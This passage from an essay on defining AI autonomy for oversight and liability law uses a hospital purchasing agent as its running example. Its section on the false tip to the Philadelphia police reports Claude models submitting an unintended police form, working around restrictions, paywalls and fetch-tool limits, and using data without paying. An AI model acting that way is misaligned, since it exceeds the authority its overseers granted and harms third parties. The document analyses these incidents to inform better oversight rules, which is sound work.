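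A new statutory definition can also change what an existing contract requires. Suppose the hospital's supplier promised in 2025 that the agent would place no "autonomous" orders above 5,000 euros, and kept the promise by requiring staff to approve every order above that amount. A later statute defines an autonomous system as any system at Level 4 or above on Feng and colleagues' scale. An agent whose user approves its important actions is at Level 4, so the approved orders would count as autonomous, and the supplier would be breaking its promise by doing what both sides had wanted. Courts usually ask what a contract's words would have meant to a reasonable reader when the parties signed it, which should protect the supplier. But if the contract says its terms follow the statute "as amended", the new definition could change the promise.

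The split would cause less trouble here. A statute that required a person to approve orders outside the approved list would add a duty without redefining any word in the contract, and the two sides could see whether their existing arrangement met the duty.

Public expectations are the hardest to carry over to a new definition, because members of the public signed no agreement and rarely read definitions. An official who relied on the 2002 memo could have announced that nobody had tortured a prisoner, and most listeners would have thought the denial covered more than the memo's definition did. A hospital could mislead patients in the same way, though less gravely, by telling them that no autonomous system buys its supplies when the law reserves the word for systems nobody can interrupt. Patients would think that somebody checked the orders. Legislators can tell courts which cases survive a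 change in definition, but they cannot control how the public understands the word, so a concept defined very differently from ordinary use should have another name.

For governance, these practical kinds of continuity generally matter more than whether the topic stays the same in the philosophers' sense. People arrange their affairs around the old meaning of a legal word, and they can lose money or protection when it changes. Legislators can address this by setting a start date, listing the rulings they want to reject, and saying whether existing contracts keep the old meaning. No similar step would settle whether the topic had survived, and if Belleri is right about loose and strict subjects, there may be nothing to settle.

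Judges do need to know what a law is about before they can decide which earlier rulings apply to it. For example, a ruling on whether a stop button makes a system less autonomous is relevant to a new law on oversight only if both concern people's ability to intervene. But judges can decide this by comparing the purposes of the old and new laws, as they already do, without a general theory of topics.

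The philosophical worry about changing the subject is most useful earlier, when legislators are deciding what to ask. A careful transition can protect every existing case and contract, but not a question that never reached a court. If a law replaced "autonomous" with "automated", for example, every existing purchasing contract might still work, yet inspectors might have no instruction to check whether the agent stops when told to.

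## Which version gives clearer oversight rules

The EU's AI Act already requires that somebody be able to stop a high-risk AI system. Under Article 14, the companies that provide such systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing a system must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
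- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar

A provider can build in all of these abilities, for example by fitting a stop button, without defining "autonomy". But another paragraph of Article 14 requires oversight to be in proportion to a system's risks, its level of autonomy and the context in which people use it. The provider therefore needs some idea of what a level of autonomy is to work out how much oversight is enough.

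Nobody has to comply with Article 14 yet. The requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment called the AI Omnibus took effect six days earlier and postponed them. The new date for stand-alone high-risk systems is 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The trade association Leaseurope gives 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems embedded in products, which include medical devices and machinery, according to the National Law Review. The hospital's purchasing agent probably falls into neither group, because the Act doesn't list ordering supplies as a high-risk use. Article 14 is still a good starting point for asking what the agent's overseers need.

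The list doesn't include timely information about problems, and a supervisor who doesn't know that anything is wrong won't use a stop button. Another article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority, but those people may still be asleep if something goes wrong at three in the morning. To catch a bad order, a supervisor at the hospital would have to know which products the agent may buy without asking, which orders differ from what the wards requested, how long each order can still be cancelled, and whether the agent stops when told to. A useful concept of autonomy would help legislators write rules that get this information to the supervisor in time.

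### A concept designed for oversight

Meaningful human control is a concept designed for roughly this purpose. Richard Moyes, of the campaign group Article 36, coined the term in 2013 when he called on the British government to regulate autonomous weapons. Critics of these weapons had three main objections: robots could not reliably tell soldiers from civilians, no machine should decide who lives or dies, and nobody could fairly be held responsible when a robot killed the wrong person. Campaigners answered all three with the principle that humans, not computers, should stay in control of decisions about lethal force, and so stay morally responsible for them.

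The principle won wide support before anyone had worked out what it required. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control Over Autonomous Systems*, tried to supply the missing theory. They started from Fischer and Ravizza's idea of guidance control, the same idea that Battaglia uses to explain what machines lack, and adapted it to people who act through machines. On their account, a system is under meaningful human control only if it meets two conditions:

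- **Tracking.** The system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings.
- **Tracing.** It is always possible to trace what the system does back to at least one person involved in designing or operating it.

Neither condition requires a person to be present. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that highly autonomous systems can and should remain under human control. If they are right, a scale from "full human control" to "full autonomy" is misleading, because a system could be fully independent and still do what its users have good reason to want.

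They also explain why having a person "in the loop" is not enough. That person may influence only the less important parts of a process, or may lack the information to do more than press a button when a light comes on. Even someone whose actions matter may not understand what the system can do. For example, a clerk who had to approve every one of the hospital's orders at night but saw only the prices would have no control over which gloves arrived.

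The clerk's case also shows why Veluwenkamp thinks causal influence is not enough for control. The clerk's approval lets the unsuitable gloves through, so it does not reduce the risk, and it would be unfair to blame the clerk for them. In the version of meaningful human control that van de Poel quotes from Veluwenkamp, both conditions must hold for a particular person. An inspector using this definition would have to name that person, which none of the proposals for redesigning autonomy requires.

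### Can limits replace supervision?

Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, argues that some versions of meaningful human control are "bans in disguise", because they require somebody to supervise a system at all times and so never allow it to work autonomously. Wood defends "off-the-loop" weapons, which nobody can guide or override after launch. A commander can control such a weapon by restricting where and when it operates and what it may target, and by making each launch a separate human decision. In Wood's terms, a weapon used like this extends the commander's will, unlike systems to which people offload their will.

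Wood's argument helps a hospital that can't afford purchasing clerks at night. If the ordering system rejects anything outside the approved list, the hospital controls which products the agent buys even when no clerk is working. On a scale based on the user's role, the agent would look as autonomous as it did without that restriction.

Wood also objects to the tracking condition, using the example of a smart office thermostat that reads its owner's body temperature to keep them comfortable. One day the owner wears a thick sweater, so the thermostat cools the room. A colleague with a medical condition is coming to a meeting and may fall ill in the cold. This gives the owner a moral reason to keep the room warm, but the thermostat doesn't respond to it. Wood says the owner still controls the thermostat and has simply forgotten about the colleague.

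The two accounts differ on what went wrong with the purchasing agent. On Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, the hospital lacked meaningful control because the agent did not respond to the hospital's good reasons for not using an unsuitable product on a patient. Wood could say that the hospital had control but used it carelessly, because it limited the price of an order but forgot to limit which products the agent could buy. The first diagnosis suggests building an agent that recognises clinical reasons, and the second suggests setting better limits.

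The thermostat example is less of a problem for the tracking condition than it seems, because the condition covers only relevant reasons. Nobody buys a thermostat to look after visitors' health, but a hospital does expect its purchasing agent to buy suitable products. Wood's approach is still much easier for an inspector to apply, because checking whether the ordering system blocks unlisted products is simpler than checking whether an agent responds to the right reasons.

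Wood assumes that the people who build and deploy these systems act in good faith, which a regulator can't assume about every supplier. The approach also depends on the system staying within its limits.

After more than a decade of work on meaningful human control, researchers were putting the concept into practice in such different ways that Simeon Calvert, of Delft University of Technology, proposed a set of principles and a general framework in 2025. Designers can use such a framework to work out what to consider, but regulators still have to decide what counts as enough. The most checkable requirements Wood cites come from the US Department of Defense, which says that trained operators must be able to readily understand an autonomous weapon, see its status, and follow clear procedures for switching it on and off.

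The idea of "meaningful human control" has lasted better than its name. The United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons now refers to "context-appropriate human judgment and control", probably because some states thought the older term had become too political, although researchers in medicine and driving have adopted it. The people who designed this concept gave it a specific meaning and a clear purpose, and they still could not keep its name in the forum it was made for. Anyone hoping to settle the meaning of "autonomy" should expect at least as much trouble.

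### Four rules for the same hospital

A regulator would write a different rule for the purchasing agent under each position on redesigning autonomy. These are plausible examples, and supporters of each position could write others.

| Position | Rule | Evidence an inspector would ask for | Would it catch the substitution? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define autonomy as a scale | An agent that buys clinical supplies may operate at Level 4 at most, so a person approves its consequential actions | The agent's declared level, its design documents and the approval records | Only if the hospital counts a substitution as consequential |
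| Stop calling machines autonomous | The hospital must list the purchasing tasks it has automated and name a person in charge of each | The list and the names | No, though it would be clear whom to ask afterwards |
| Split the concept | Separate limits on what the agent may buy unasked, how much of a request it may fill in, and how quickly it must stop | Permission settings, a comparison of requests with orders, and the results of stop tests at night | Yes, if the product was outside the agent's authority |
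| Leave the general concept alone | No unreviewed substitution of any product that staff use on patients | Every order that differs from its request, with the reviewer's name and the time of review | Yes |

The scale works poorly here because its levels describe the agent's usual relationship with its user, while the harm came from one unusual order. The hospital could meet the Level 4 rule with its existing approval requirement for orders above 5,000 euros, but the cheap substitute would still go through. Moving the agent down to Level 3, where a person comments on its plans, would probably catch the substitution, but staff would also have to discuss routine orders, such as printer paper.

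A rule about substitutions uses staff time much better. Staff currently check 20 of the 400 monthly orders. If they pick at random, a harmful order has a one in twenty chance of being checked. If 20 orders a month are substitutions, staff could check all of them before they go out, with no more checks than they make today. Measured by the share of orders nobody checks, the agent would be as independent as before, but patients would be much safer.

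The rules also differ in how easily an outsider can check them, whether they separate cases that need different duties, how hard they are to game, and whether they avoid suggesting that the machine is answerable. An outsider can easily check the list of automated tasks, and "automated" is the least likely of the four terms to make the agent seem answerable. But a program that reorders paper every Monday is also automated, so the word does not separate it from an agent that chooses surgical gloves. The scale separates those two, but a hospital can game it by adding an approval button that everyone clicks, and it keeps the word "autonomy", which makes machines sound responsible for themselves.

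The ban on unreviewed substitutions looks strongest, since an inspector can check it from records without judging the machine's character. But it has a loophole, because an order counts as a substitution only if it differs from what the ward requested. If wards stopped asking for a particular product and typed "gloves", almost any pair would match the request. Recorded substitutions would then fall towards zero while the agent made more choices than before, even if nobody intended this. An inspector who measured goal latitude separately would notice that the requests had become vaguer.

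Splitting the concept of autonomy into separate properties works better for deciding what the rules should cover, while specific concepts such as "unreviewed substitution" work better for writing the rules. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because a regulator could examine the separate properties, find the one that endangers patients, and write a narrow rule about it without using the word "autonomy". A scale could still help decide which agents deserve this much attention, since nobody will examine simple systems such as spam filters this closely.

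Meaningful human control is less useful to an inspector than either of the other rules, because people can disagree at length about which reasons are relevant. But it does catch a failure the others can miss. A hospital might satisfy the tracing condition on paper by naming a junior clerk as the agent's supervisor. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warn that holding people responsible when they lack the necessary knowledge, capacity or opportunity can be unfair and hard to enforce. An inspector should therefore ask whether the named person could have known about the substitution and had time to cancel it.

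### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

A real case is a better test of these ideas than an invented hospital. On 9 October 2026 Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, a report on actions its Claude models had taken on real websites that no one intended, during tests and internal use. The report sorts the cases into four groups: running commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form, reaching data behind a fee or other restriction, and getting round limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic said the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact.

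The best-known case involved Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. Anthropic had told it to make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and filled in a form saying it might have information about one of them. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them in October, and found that the site had marked it as spam and never forwarded it to them.

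Delegated authority is the property that most clearly failed. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that Claude's instructions "did not rule out form submissions". The instructions did prohibit logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive. Nobody had decided whether the model could send a form to the police, just as nobody at the hospital had decided whether the agent could buy unapproved products.

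Two other properties made the gap worse. The model had very wide goal latitude, because it was inventing its own tasks, and a great deal of operational independence. Bot Mutiny cites a report that Anthropic did not discover the tip until 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. There is no sign of self-legislation, since Anthropic thinks Claude was only producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone. Nobody tested the model's responsiveness to correction, because nobody knew there was anything to correct.

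The instructions also show the risk of relying on narrow rules. Anthropic had a sensible list of specific prohibitions, but the harm came through something that wasn't on it. A list of permitted actions would have been safer. If the instructions had allowed the model only to read pages, it would have needed new permission to send anything, whether or not anyone had anticipated murder tips.

In most of the other cases, by contrast, there was a limit and the model got past it. Fortune quotes Anthropic's description of these cases as "persistence", in which Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping" when it cannot complete a task. During one researcher's statistics project, for example, a Claude model obtained data from a state agency without paying the fee.

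An agent can be entirely faithful to its assigned goal and still be dangerous because it treats every barrier as part of the problem to solve. Claude's actions therefore do not show that it had started choosing its own purposes. Anthropic wrote that in a separate set of cybersecurity incidents, the models "never deviated from attempting to solve the exercises they were given", and that in some cases they tried to stop. The models still took actions that Anthropic called misaligned. A regulator who worried only about AI systems with goals of their own could have examined these models and found no such goals.

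A single autonomy level would not have distinguished these failures. The run that produced the false tip seems to be at Level 5 on Feng and colleagues' scale, where the user only watches the logs, but so are all the runs of the same test in which nothing went wrong. Declaring the level might still have helped, because it would have prompted somebody to ask who was watching the logs.

Under the formula that Trumpler and colleagues tested, the model that sent the tip would get the highest possible score of 1 if it consulted nobody, because it created its own tasks. The Claude model on the statistics project would score only 0.5 with equal weights if the researcher set every task and the model never consulted anyone, yet it was the one that got round a restriction. A regulator who used the score to decide which system to inspect first would have overlooked it.

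The single number would also not have reflected the remedy. Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour. A model in an offline test can't send anything to the police, but it may run for just as long without supervision and invent just as many tasks, so its level and its score could stay the same.

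The six separate properties do better, but they don't quite cover the workarounds either. A fee or a blocked page is a restriction that somebody, often outside the company, set in advance. An agent might be perfectly responsive to correction, obeying every command to stop, and still ignore these restrictions. Anyone who adopts the split should therefore add respect for standing limits as a separate property, or widen responsiveness to correction to include it. Wood's case for control without supervision depends on this property more than any other, unless the system cannot get past the limits.

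Outsiders would find it hard to check. The public knows about the October cases mainly because Anthropic chose to disclose them. Bot Mutiny quotes Conrad Stosz, a former head of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, as saying that the disclosure shows the need for "independent, credible, third-party verification". An inspector at the hospital could try a simple version in a copy of the ordering system, by blocking the usual supplier of gloves, leaving a less obvious way to buy them, and seeing whether the agent reported the problem or found the other way.

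## Which version gives clearer liability rules

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), known as AB 316, has barred defendants since 1 January 2026 from arguing that an autonomous agent is responsible for its own decisions. The ban applies to anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm. If the patient sued in California, the ban would probably cover the developer that trained the underlying model, the supplier that built and sold the purchasing agent, and the hospital.

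### What AB 316 bans

AB 316 refers to autonomy twice, in different senses. It first defines AI as a system that "varies in its level of autonomy" and infers from its input how to generate outputs, which is close to the definition in the EU's AI Act. Legislators took this wording from an earlier California law. In this sense, autonomy is a matter of degree and nearly every AI system has some.

The ban concerns the claim that an AI system "autonomously caused the harm", where "autonomously" has to mean more than "without supervision". Defendants can sometimes avoid liability by showing that an independent force broke the causal chain between their conduct and the injury. The California Assembly's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), an official analysis of the bill, explains that legislators wanted to stop defendants from treating an AI system as such an "independent cause".

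The harmful order was autonomous in the first sense, because nobody supervised it. But the hospital had let the agent choose products, so the agent was not the only cause. A judge applying AB 316 would not have to work out the agent's level of autonomy, so the vague definition matters little. Confusing the two senses would matter more. If "autonomously" in the ban meant "unsupervised", the supplier might be barred from showing that the hospital left 380 orders a month unchecked, which is important evidence about whether the hospital was careful.

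Industry groups had a similar worry. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) quotes TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, which feared that courts might exclude any evidence about an AI system, even evidence of what caused the harm, whether anyone could have foreseen it, or who else was at fault. TechNet also thought the bill might make companies liable however careful they had been. Legislators later added a paragraph that lets defendants use any other defence, including evidence about causation or foreseeability, and argue that someone else was partly to blame. In the Children's Advocacy Institute's *Request for Signature* (2025), a co-sponsor of the bill told the governor that the Senate's amendments had removed the opposition.

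The remaining ban only stops the supplier from arguing that the agent acted on its own. The supplier can still argue that nobody could have predicted what the agent would do, and a competent lawyer would choose that argument. The Assembly's analysis is confusing on this point. One passage describes the bill as an attempt to rule out the argument that an AI system "acted unforeseeably", but according to the summary, evidence about foreseeability is still allowed, and the text of the law supports the summary.

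### The Air Canada case

Supporters of AB 316 often cited a Canadian case. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could buy a full-fare ticket to his grandmother's funeral and claim a bereavement discount afterwards. The airline refused to pay because its policy required passengers to apply before the flight. Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. The tribunal took Air Canada to be suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called this "a remarkable submission". It ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars in damages and fees, because a company is responsible for all the information on its website, whether it comes from a chatbot or an ordinary page.

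Air Canada lost without any special law, so the case is weak evidence that California needed one. The California Senate Judiciary Committee acknowledged that it knew of no defendant who had won with such a defence. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) calls the defence theoretical, apparently unused in California and unlikely to work. The law firm Baker Botts has since written that some AI developers had tried it, but the committees' example was an airline, not a developer.

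The Children's Advocacy Institute argued more convincingly that a clear rule would prevent years of litigation and encourage companies to settle. It also pointed out that an AI system has no bank account or insurance, so an injured person who could only blame the system would get nothing. The institute compared AI to a dangerous dog, whose negligent owner cannot shift the blame to the dog. California goes further with dogs and makes owners liable for most bites even if they were careful. AB 316 does not do this for AI, so the patient would still have to prove negligence or some other ground for liability.

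No court appears to have applied AB 316 in a published ruling during its first eleven months. The best-known lawsuits against AI companies concern what chatbots said to vulnerable people, and they rely on older law. For example, *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), filed in San Francisco in June, claims under both strict product liability and negligence that OpenAI's product had a defective design and inadequate warnings. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) finds that several other cases also rely on familiar legal doctrines. Some of the leading cases may never produce a ruling. *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* (Calvert, 2026) reported that families suing the company behind Character.AI were likely to settle.

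### What if everyone was careful?

AB 316 removes a defense, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone is liable. If the developer, supplier and hospital had all tested the agent thoroughly, and nobody could have foreseen the harmful substitution, the patient could lose a negligence case against all three. This would be a responsibility gap in law, and many philosophers think there can be one in morality too.

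Himmelreich and Köhler (2022), in *Responsible AI Through Conceptual Engineering*, argue that the dispute about these gaps is partly a dispute about which concept of responsibility to use. They set out the usual argument for a gap roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it.
2. When a sufficiently independent AI system causes harm, no person had enough control.
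3. The system isn't a moral agent, so it can't be responsible either.
4. Therefore nobody is responsible.

The first two steps depend on what "control" means and whether responsibility requires it. If people are responsible only when they can make the system follow their plans, gaps in responsibility seem unavoidable. The philosopher Sven Nyholm proposes a weaker requirement that would close many of these gaps. On his view, people can be responsible for what a system does because they started it and continue to supervise and manage it.

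Himmelreich and Köhler would choose between versions of the concept by how well each does its jobs, of which they describe six:

- **Ledger:** keeping a record of a person's conduct in order to evaluate them
- **Answerability:** identifying who has to explain what happened
- **Communication and education:** teaching people what others expect of them
- **Desert:** working out what treatment people deserve
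- **Incentives:** encouraging people to behave better
- **Compensation:** deciding who should pay for the damage

They argue that supervision serves these purposes at least as well as strong control. For instance, the hospital could owe the patient an explanation and compensation even though nobody there chose the product. Holding the hospital responsible would also encourage it to supervise the agent better.

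Desert is the hardest of the six, because it seems unfair to blame people for something they could not control. Himmelreich and Köhler answer with two examples. An adult who starts a bank robbery with a child seems to deserve blame if the child injures a bystander. Someone who presses a useless button that has a small chance of killing a person also seems to deserve blame if the person dies. But the robber and the button-presser did something wrong at the start, while a hospital that buys a well-tested agent to order gloves did not. The examples therefore don't show that a careful hospital deserves blame for a harm nobody could foresee, which is the case that creates the gap. Himmelreich and Köhler also set aside the question of what people could have foreseen, and a supervisor may be no better at predicting an agent than anyone else.

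Legislators can avoid much of this difficulty because they don't have to use one concept for all six jobs. A law could require the hospital to investigate the injury, explain it to the patient and pay compensation without deciding whether the hospital deserves blame, which philosophers may never agree on. It could reserve fines for careless organisations.

### How people assign causes to AI

Judges and juries rely partly on common sense when they decide what caused an injury. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) tested how people's judgements change as an AI system acts more independently. In five online experiments, 689 people in the UK and US read about an AI system that stole money by hacking bank accounts. They then rated the system and its user from 0 to 100 on how far each had caused the losses, deserved blame and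 could have foreseen what happened.

The second experiment had about 160 participants and compared three versions of the story. In the first, the user told the AI to make money by hacking accounts. In the second, the user asked it only to make money, and the AI chose the method. In the third, the AI decided for itself that it wanted more power and stole money to get it.

| Who chose what | User as cause | AI as cause | Blame for user | Blame for AI |
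|---|---|---|---|---|
| User chose the goal and the method | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| User chose the goal, AI chose the method | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
| AI chose both | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 |

People's judgements changed greatly when the AI chose the method, but hardly at all when it also chose the goal, so goal latitude apparently mattered much more to them than self-legislation. However, the user in the first version asked for a crime, while the user in the second made an innocent request. People may have blamed the second user less because the request was innocent, not because the AI was more independent.

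The fourth experiment added the AI's developer, who had either ignored the results of security tests or failed to run them. Participants considered the developer a major cause. They gave the user lower ratings than in the earlier experiment, but their ratings of the AI barely changed. Carro and Lagnado see this as evidence against the responsibility gap, because people still held humans responsible even when they thought the AI had played a leading part. But the developer in the story was careless, and the gap arises only when everyone has been careful. A survey also can't show whether people's judgements are fair.

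In the fifth experiment, participants read about an AI made up of two components, a language model that planned the theft and a separate tool that carried it out. When the user had only asked for money, they rated the user's causal role at 25, compared with 51 in a different group that had read about a single system. Blame for the user was 28, compared with 50. A hospital's defence lawyers could therefore have a reason to describe its purchasing agent to a jury as a chain of components, even though this would not change what the hospital had done.

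Carro and Lagnado warn that their results may not apply in other settings. They tested one kind of crime, and their participants gave opinions instead of deciding real cases with evidence and a judge's instructions. Their original story also described the AI as deciding "autonomously" to hack the accounts, so the experiments can't separate the effect of that word from the effect of the facts. To test whether the word shifts blame away from makers, researchers would need to give people the same facts in different words. If people do think this way, jurors could still blame the agent even though AB 316 can stop lawyers from doing so.

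### Naming the responsible people in advance

The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* deals with responsibility before anyone gets hurt. It defines a vehicle as travelling "autonomously" if its equipment, rather than a person, controls its motion, and nobody is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention". Both conditions concern operational independence, so an official can check them without asking whether the car made a decision or had goals of its own.

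The Act then attaches responsibilities to specific roles.

| Role | Who has it | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised self-driving entity | The organisation named in a public register for each authorised vehicle | Making sure the vehicle can still drive itself safely and legally |
| Licensed operator | The organisation that oversees journeys without a person ready to drive | Detecting problems during the journey and responding to them |
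| User-in-charge | A person in the vehicle who could take control but isn't driving | Taking over when the vehicle asks, within the time allowed |

A user-in-charge generally commits no offence if the car drives badly while driving itself. That protection normally ends once the car has asked them to take over and the time to do so has run out. They must still be fit and qualified to drive.

Under the Act, officials don't even have to decide what the car intended. A vehicle "commits a traffic infraction" if it does something that would be an offence, or bring a penalty charge, if a person were in control. In deciding whether it would be an offence, officials must assume that nobody can prove anything about that hypothetical person's state of mind. An infraction gives the government grounds to suspend the vehicle's authorisation, so the consequences fall on the people responsible for the vehicle.

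These sections had not come into force by June 2026, so nobody knows how well they work. They also concern regulation and criminal offences, not compensation. Under a separate law from 2018, the vehicle's insurer generally pays an injured person first and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault.

A law on purchasing agents could borrow this structure by defining an order as autonomous if software chose the product while nobody was watching and ready to intervene. If staff at the hospital checked their 20 orders only after the agent had sent them, all 400 monthly orders would count as autonomous. The law could then require the hospital to name an operator with a duty to detect and respond to bad orders at any hour. The word "autonomous" would work well here because it would establish when someone has a duty instead of describing the agent's character.

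### What the patient would have to prove

To win a negligence case in California, the patient would have to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused their injury. The Assembly's analysis gives the example of a company that sells navigation software without testing how it handles road closures. At a closed road, the software makes the vehicle accelerate, and it hits a pedestrian. The pedestrian can win by showing that the company should have run the tests, whatever the software "decided" to do.

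The separate properties of the purchasing agent help with different parts of the patient's case.

| Legal question | Most relevant properties | What they could show |
|---|---|---|
| Could the defendant have foreseen the harm? | Goal latitude and capability | The agent was free to choose products, and tests had shown that it was bad at comparing them |
| Did the defendant breach a duty of care? | Delegated authority and operational independence | The hospital let the agent buy unapproved products and didn't check those orders |
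| Did the breach cause the injury? | Operational independence and responsiveness to correction | Somebody could have caught the order in time, and the agent would have obeyed a command to stop |

Self-legislation is much less useful. If the agent had developed its own aims, the harm might have been harder to foresee, but the court would still have to ask what the people responsible for the agent should have done.

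Being specific about supervision matters because a careless failure to supervise may not have caused the injury. Suppose the patient's lawyer argues that the hospital should have checked 40 of the month's 400 orders instead of 20. If staff picked orders at random, this would have raised the chance of checking the harmful one from 5 to 10 per cent. The argument would probably fail, because the patient normally has to show that proper care would more likely than not have prevented the injury. By the same reasoning, the patient could win only if proper care required checking more than 200 orders.

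The patient would have a stronger case arguing that staff should have checked every substitution, because they would then have seen the harmful order. But the patient would still have to show that a competent person would have noticed the problem.

More than one defendant may have been careless. For example, the supplier might have sold the agent with substitutions switched on, and the hospital might never have checked the setting. AB 316 lets each present evidence about the other's fault.

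### The four positions in court

Legislators could base liability rules on any of the four positions on redesigning autonomy. Each would give the developer, supplier and hospital somewhat different duties.

| Position | Developer | Supplier | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define autonomy as a scale | Mostly unaffected, since a model has no level until somebody builds it into an agent | At fault if the agent operated above its declared level | At fault if it didn't provide the supervision that the level required |
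| Stop calling machines autonomous | Loses a convenient way to blame the agent | Loses the same excuse | Loses the same excuse, and may have to name a person in charge |
| Split the concept | At fault if it hid tests showing that the model compared products badly | At fault if its default settings gave the agent too much latitude, or if the stop command didn't work | At fault if it authorised unapproved products or left risky orders unchecked |
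| Leave the general concept alone and ban unreviewed substitutions | Usually outside the rule | At fault if its software couldn't hold a substitution for review | At fault if it let the order go out without a review |

The scale could weaken the patient's case. If the hospital had followed every requirement for a Level 4 agent, it would cite this as evidence that it had been careful, even though those requirements didn't cover a cheap substitution. Judges don't have to treat compliance with a standard as proof of reasonable care, but it often helps a defendant.

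Dropping the word "autonomy" would add little to what California's AB 316 already does. A single sentence in the law bars defendants from using autonomy as a defense, and engineers can go on using the word. The ban also applies to a company that says its "automated" system caused the harm by itself, as long as courts look at the substance of the argument.

Splitting the concept gives lawyers the best questions to ask, especially when no rule covers what went wrong. It could also make trials longer and more expensive, because each side might hire an expert to measure each property. A specific ban would be much easier to apply. The patient would need the original request, the order and proof that nobody had reviewed the change. In many places, breaching a safety rule is strong evidence of negligence. But the ban would not help if the agent had ordered the right product and sent it to the wrong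 ward.

### When nobody has to prove carelessness

Strict liability removes some of these questions, because the injured person doesn't have to show that the defendant was careless. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive applies strict liability to products, including software and AI systems, that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

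The Directive does not define autonomy, and a manufacturer gains nothing by showing that its product acted independently. When judges decide whether a product is defective, they must consider any ability it has to keep learning or acquire new features after it goes on sale. According to the preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm this causes.

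Under the Directive, liability can depend on the manufacturer's control over the product, rather than the product's control over itself. A manufacturer can usually escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when the product went on sale. This defence fails if the defect came from software, an update or a missing safety update that was within the manufacturer's control. Being able to supply updates counts as control. A supplier that updates the purchasing agent every month therefore couldn't avoid liability by saying that the agent had changed since the hospital bought it.

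Judges can also presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the damage, if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. A manufacturer still has a defence if scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, but not merely because the company itself failed to foresee it. Member states may remove this defence in some cases.

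In the hospital's case, the patient could sue the supplier as the agent's manufacturer, and possibly the developer if a defect in its model had made the agent defective. The Directive normally wouldn't apply to the hospital, which used the agent but didn't manufacture it, so the patient would have to sue the hospital under national law. The Directive also wouldn't cover an agent that the supplier had put on the market in 2025.

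Proving a defect could still be hard. The agent may have worked as its designers intended when it replaced an unavailable product with another. The patient's lawyer would have to argue that people are entitled to expect hospital software not to swap clinical products without warning anyone. The court would need to know how freely the agent could choose products and how well it compared them, but not how autonomous it was or whether the supplier had been careless. If the supplier had included a screen for reviewing substitutions and the hospital had switched it off, the agent might not be defective, and the patient would have to prove that the hospital was careless.
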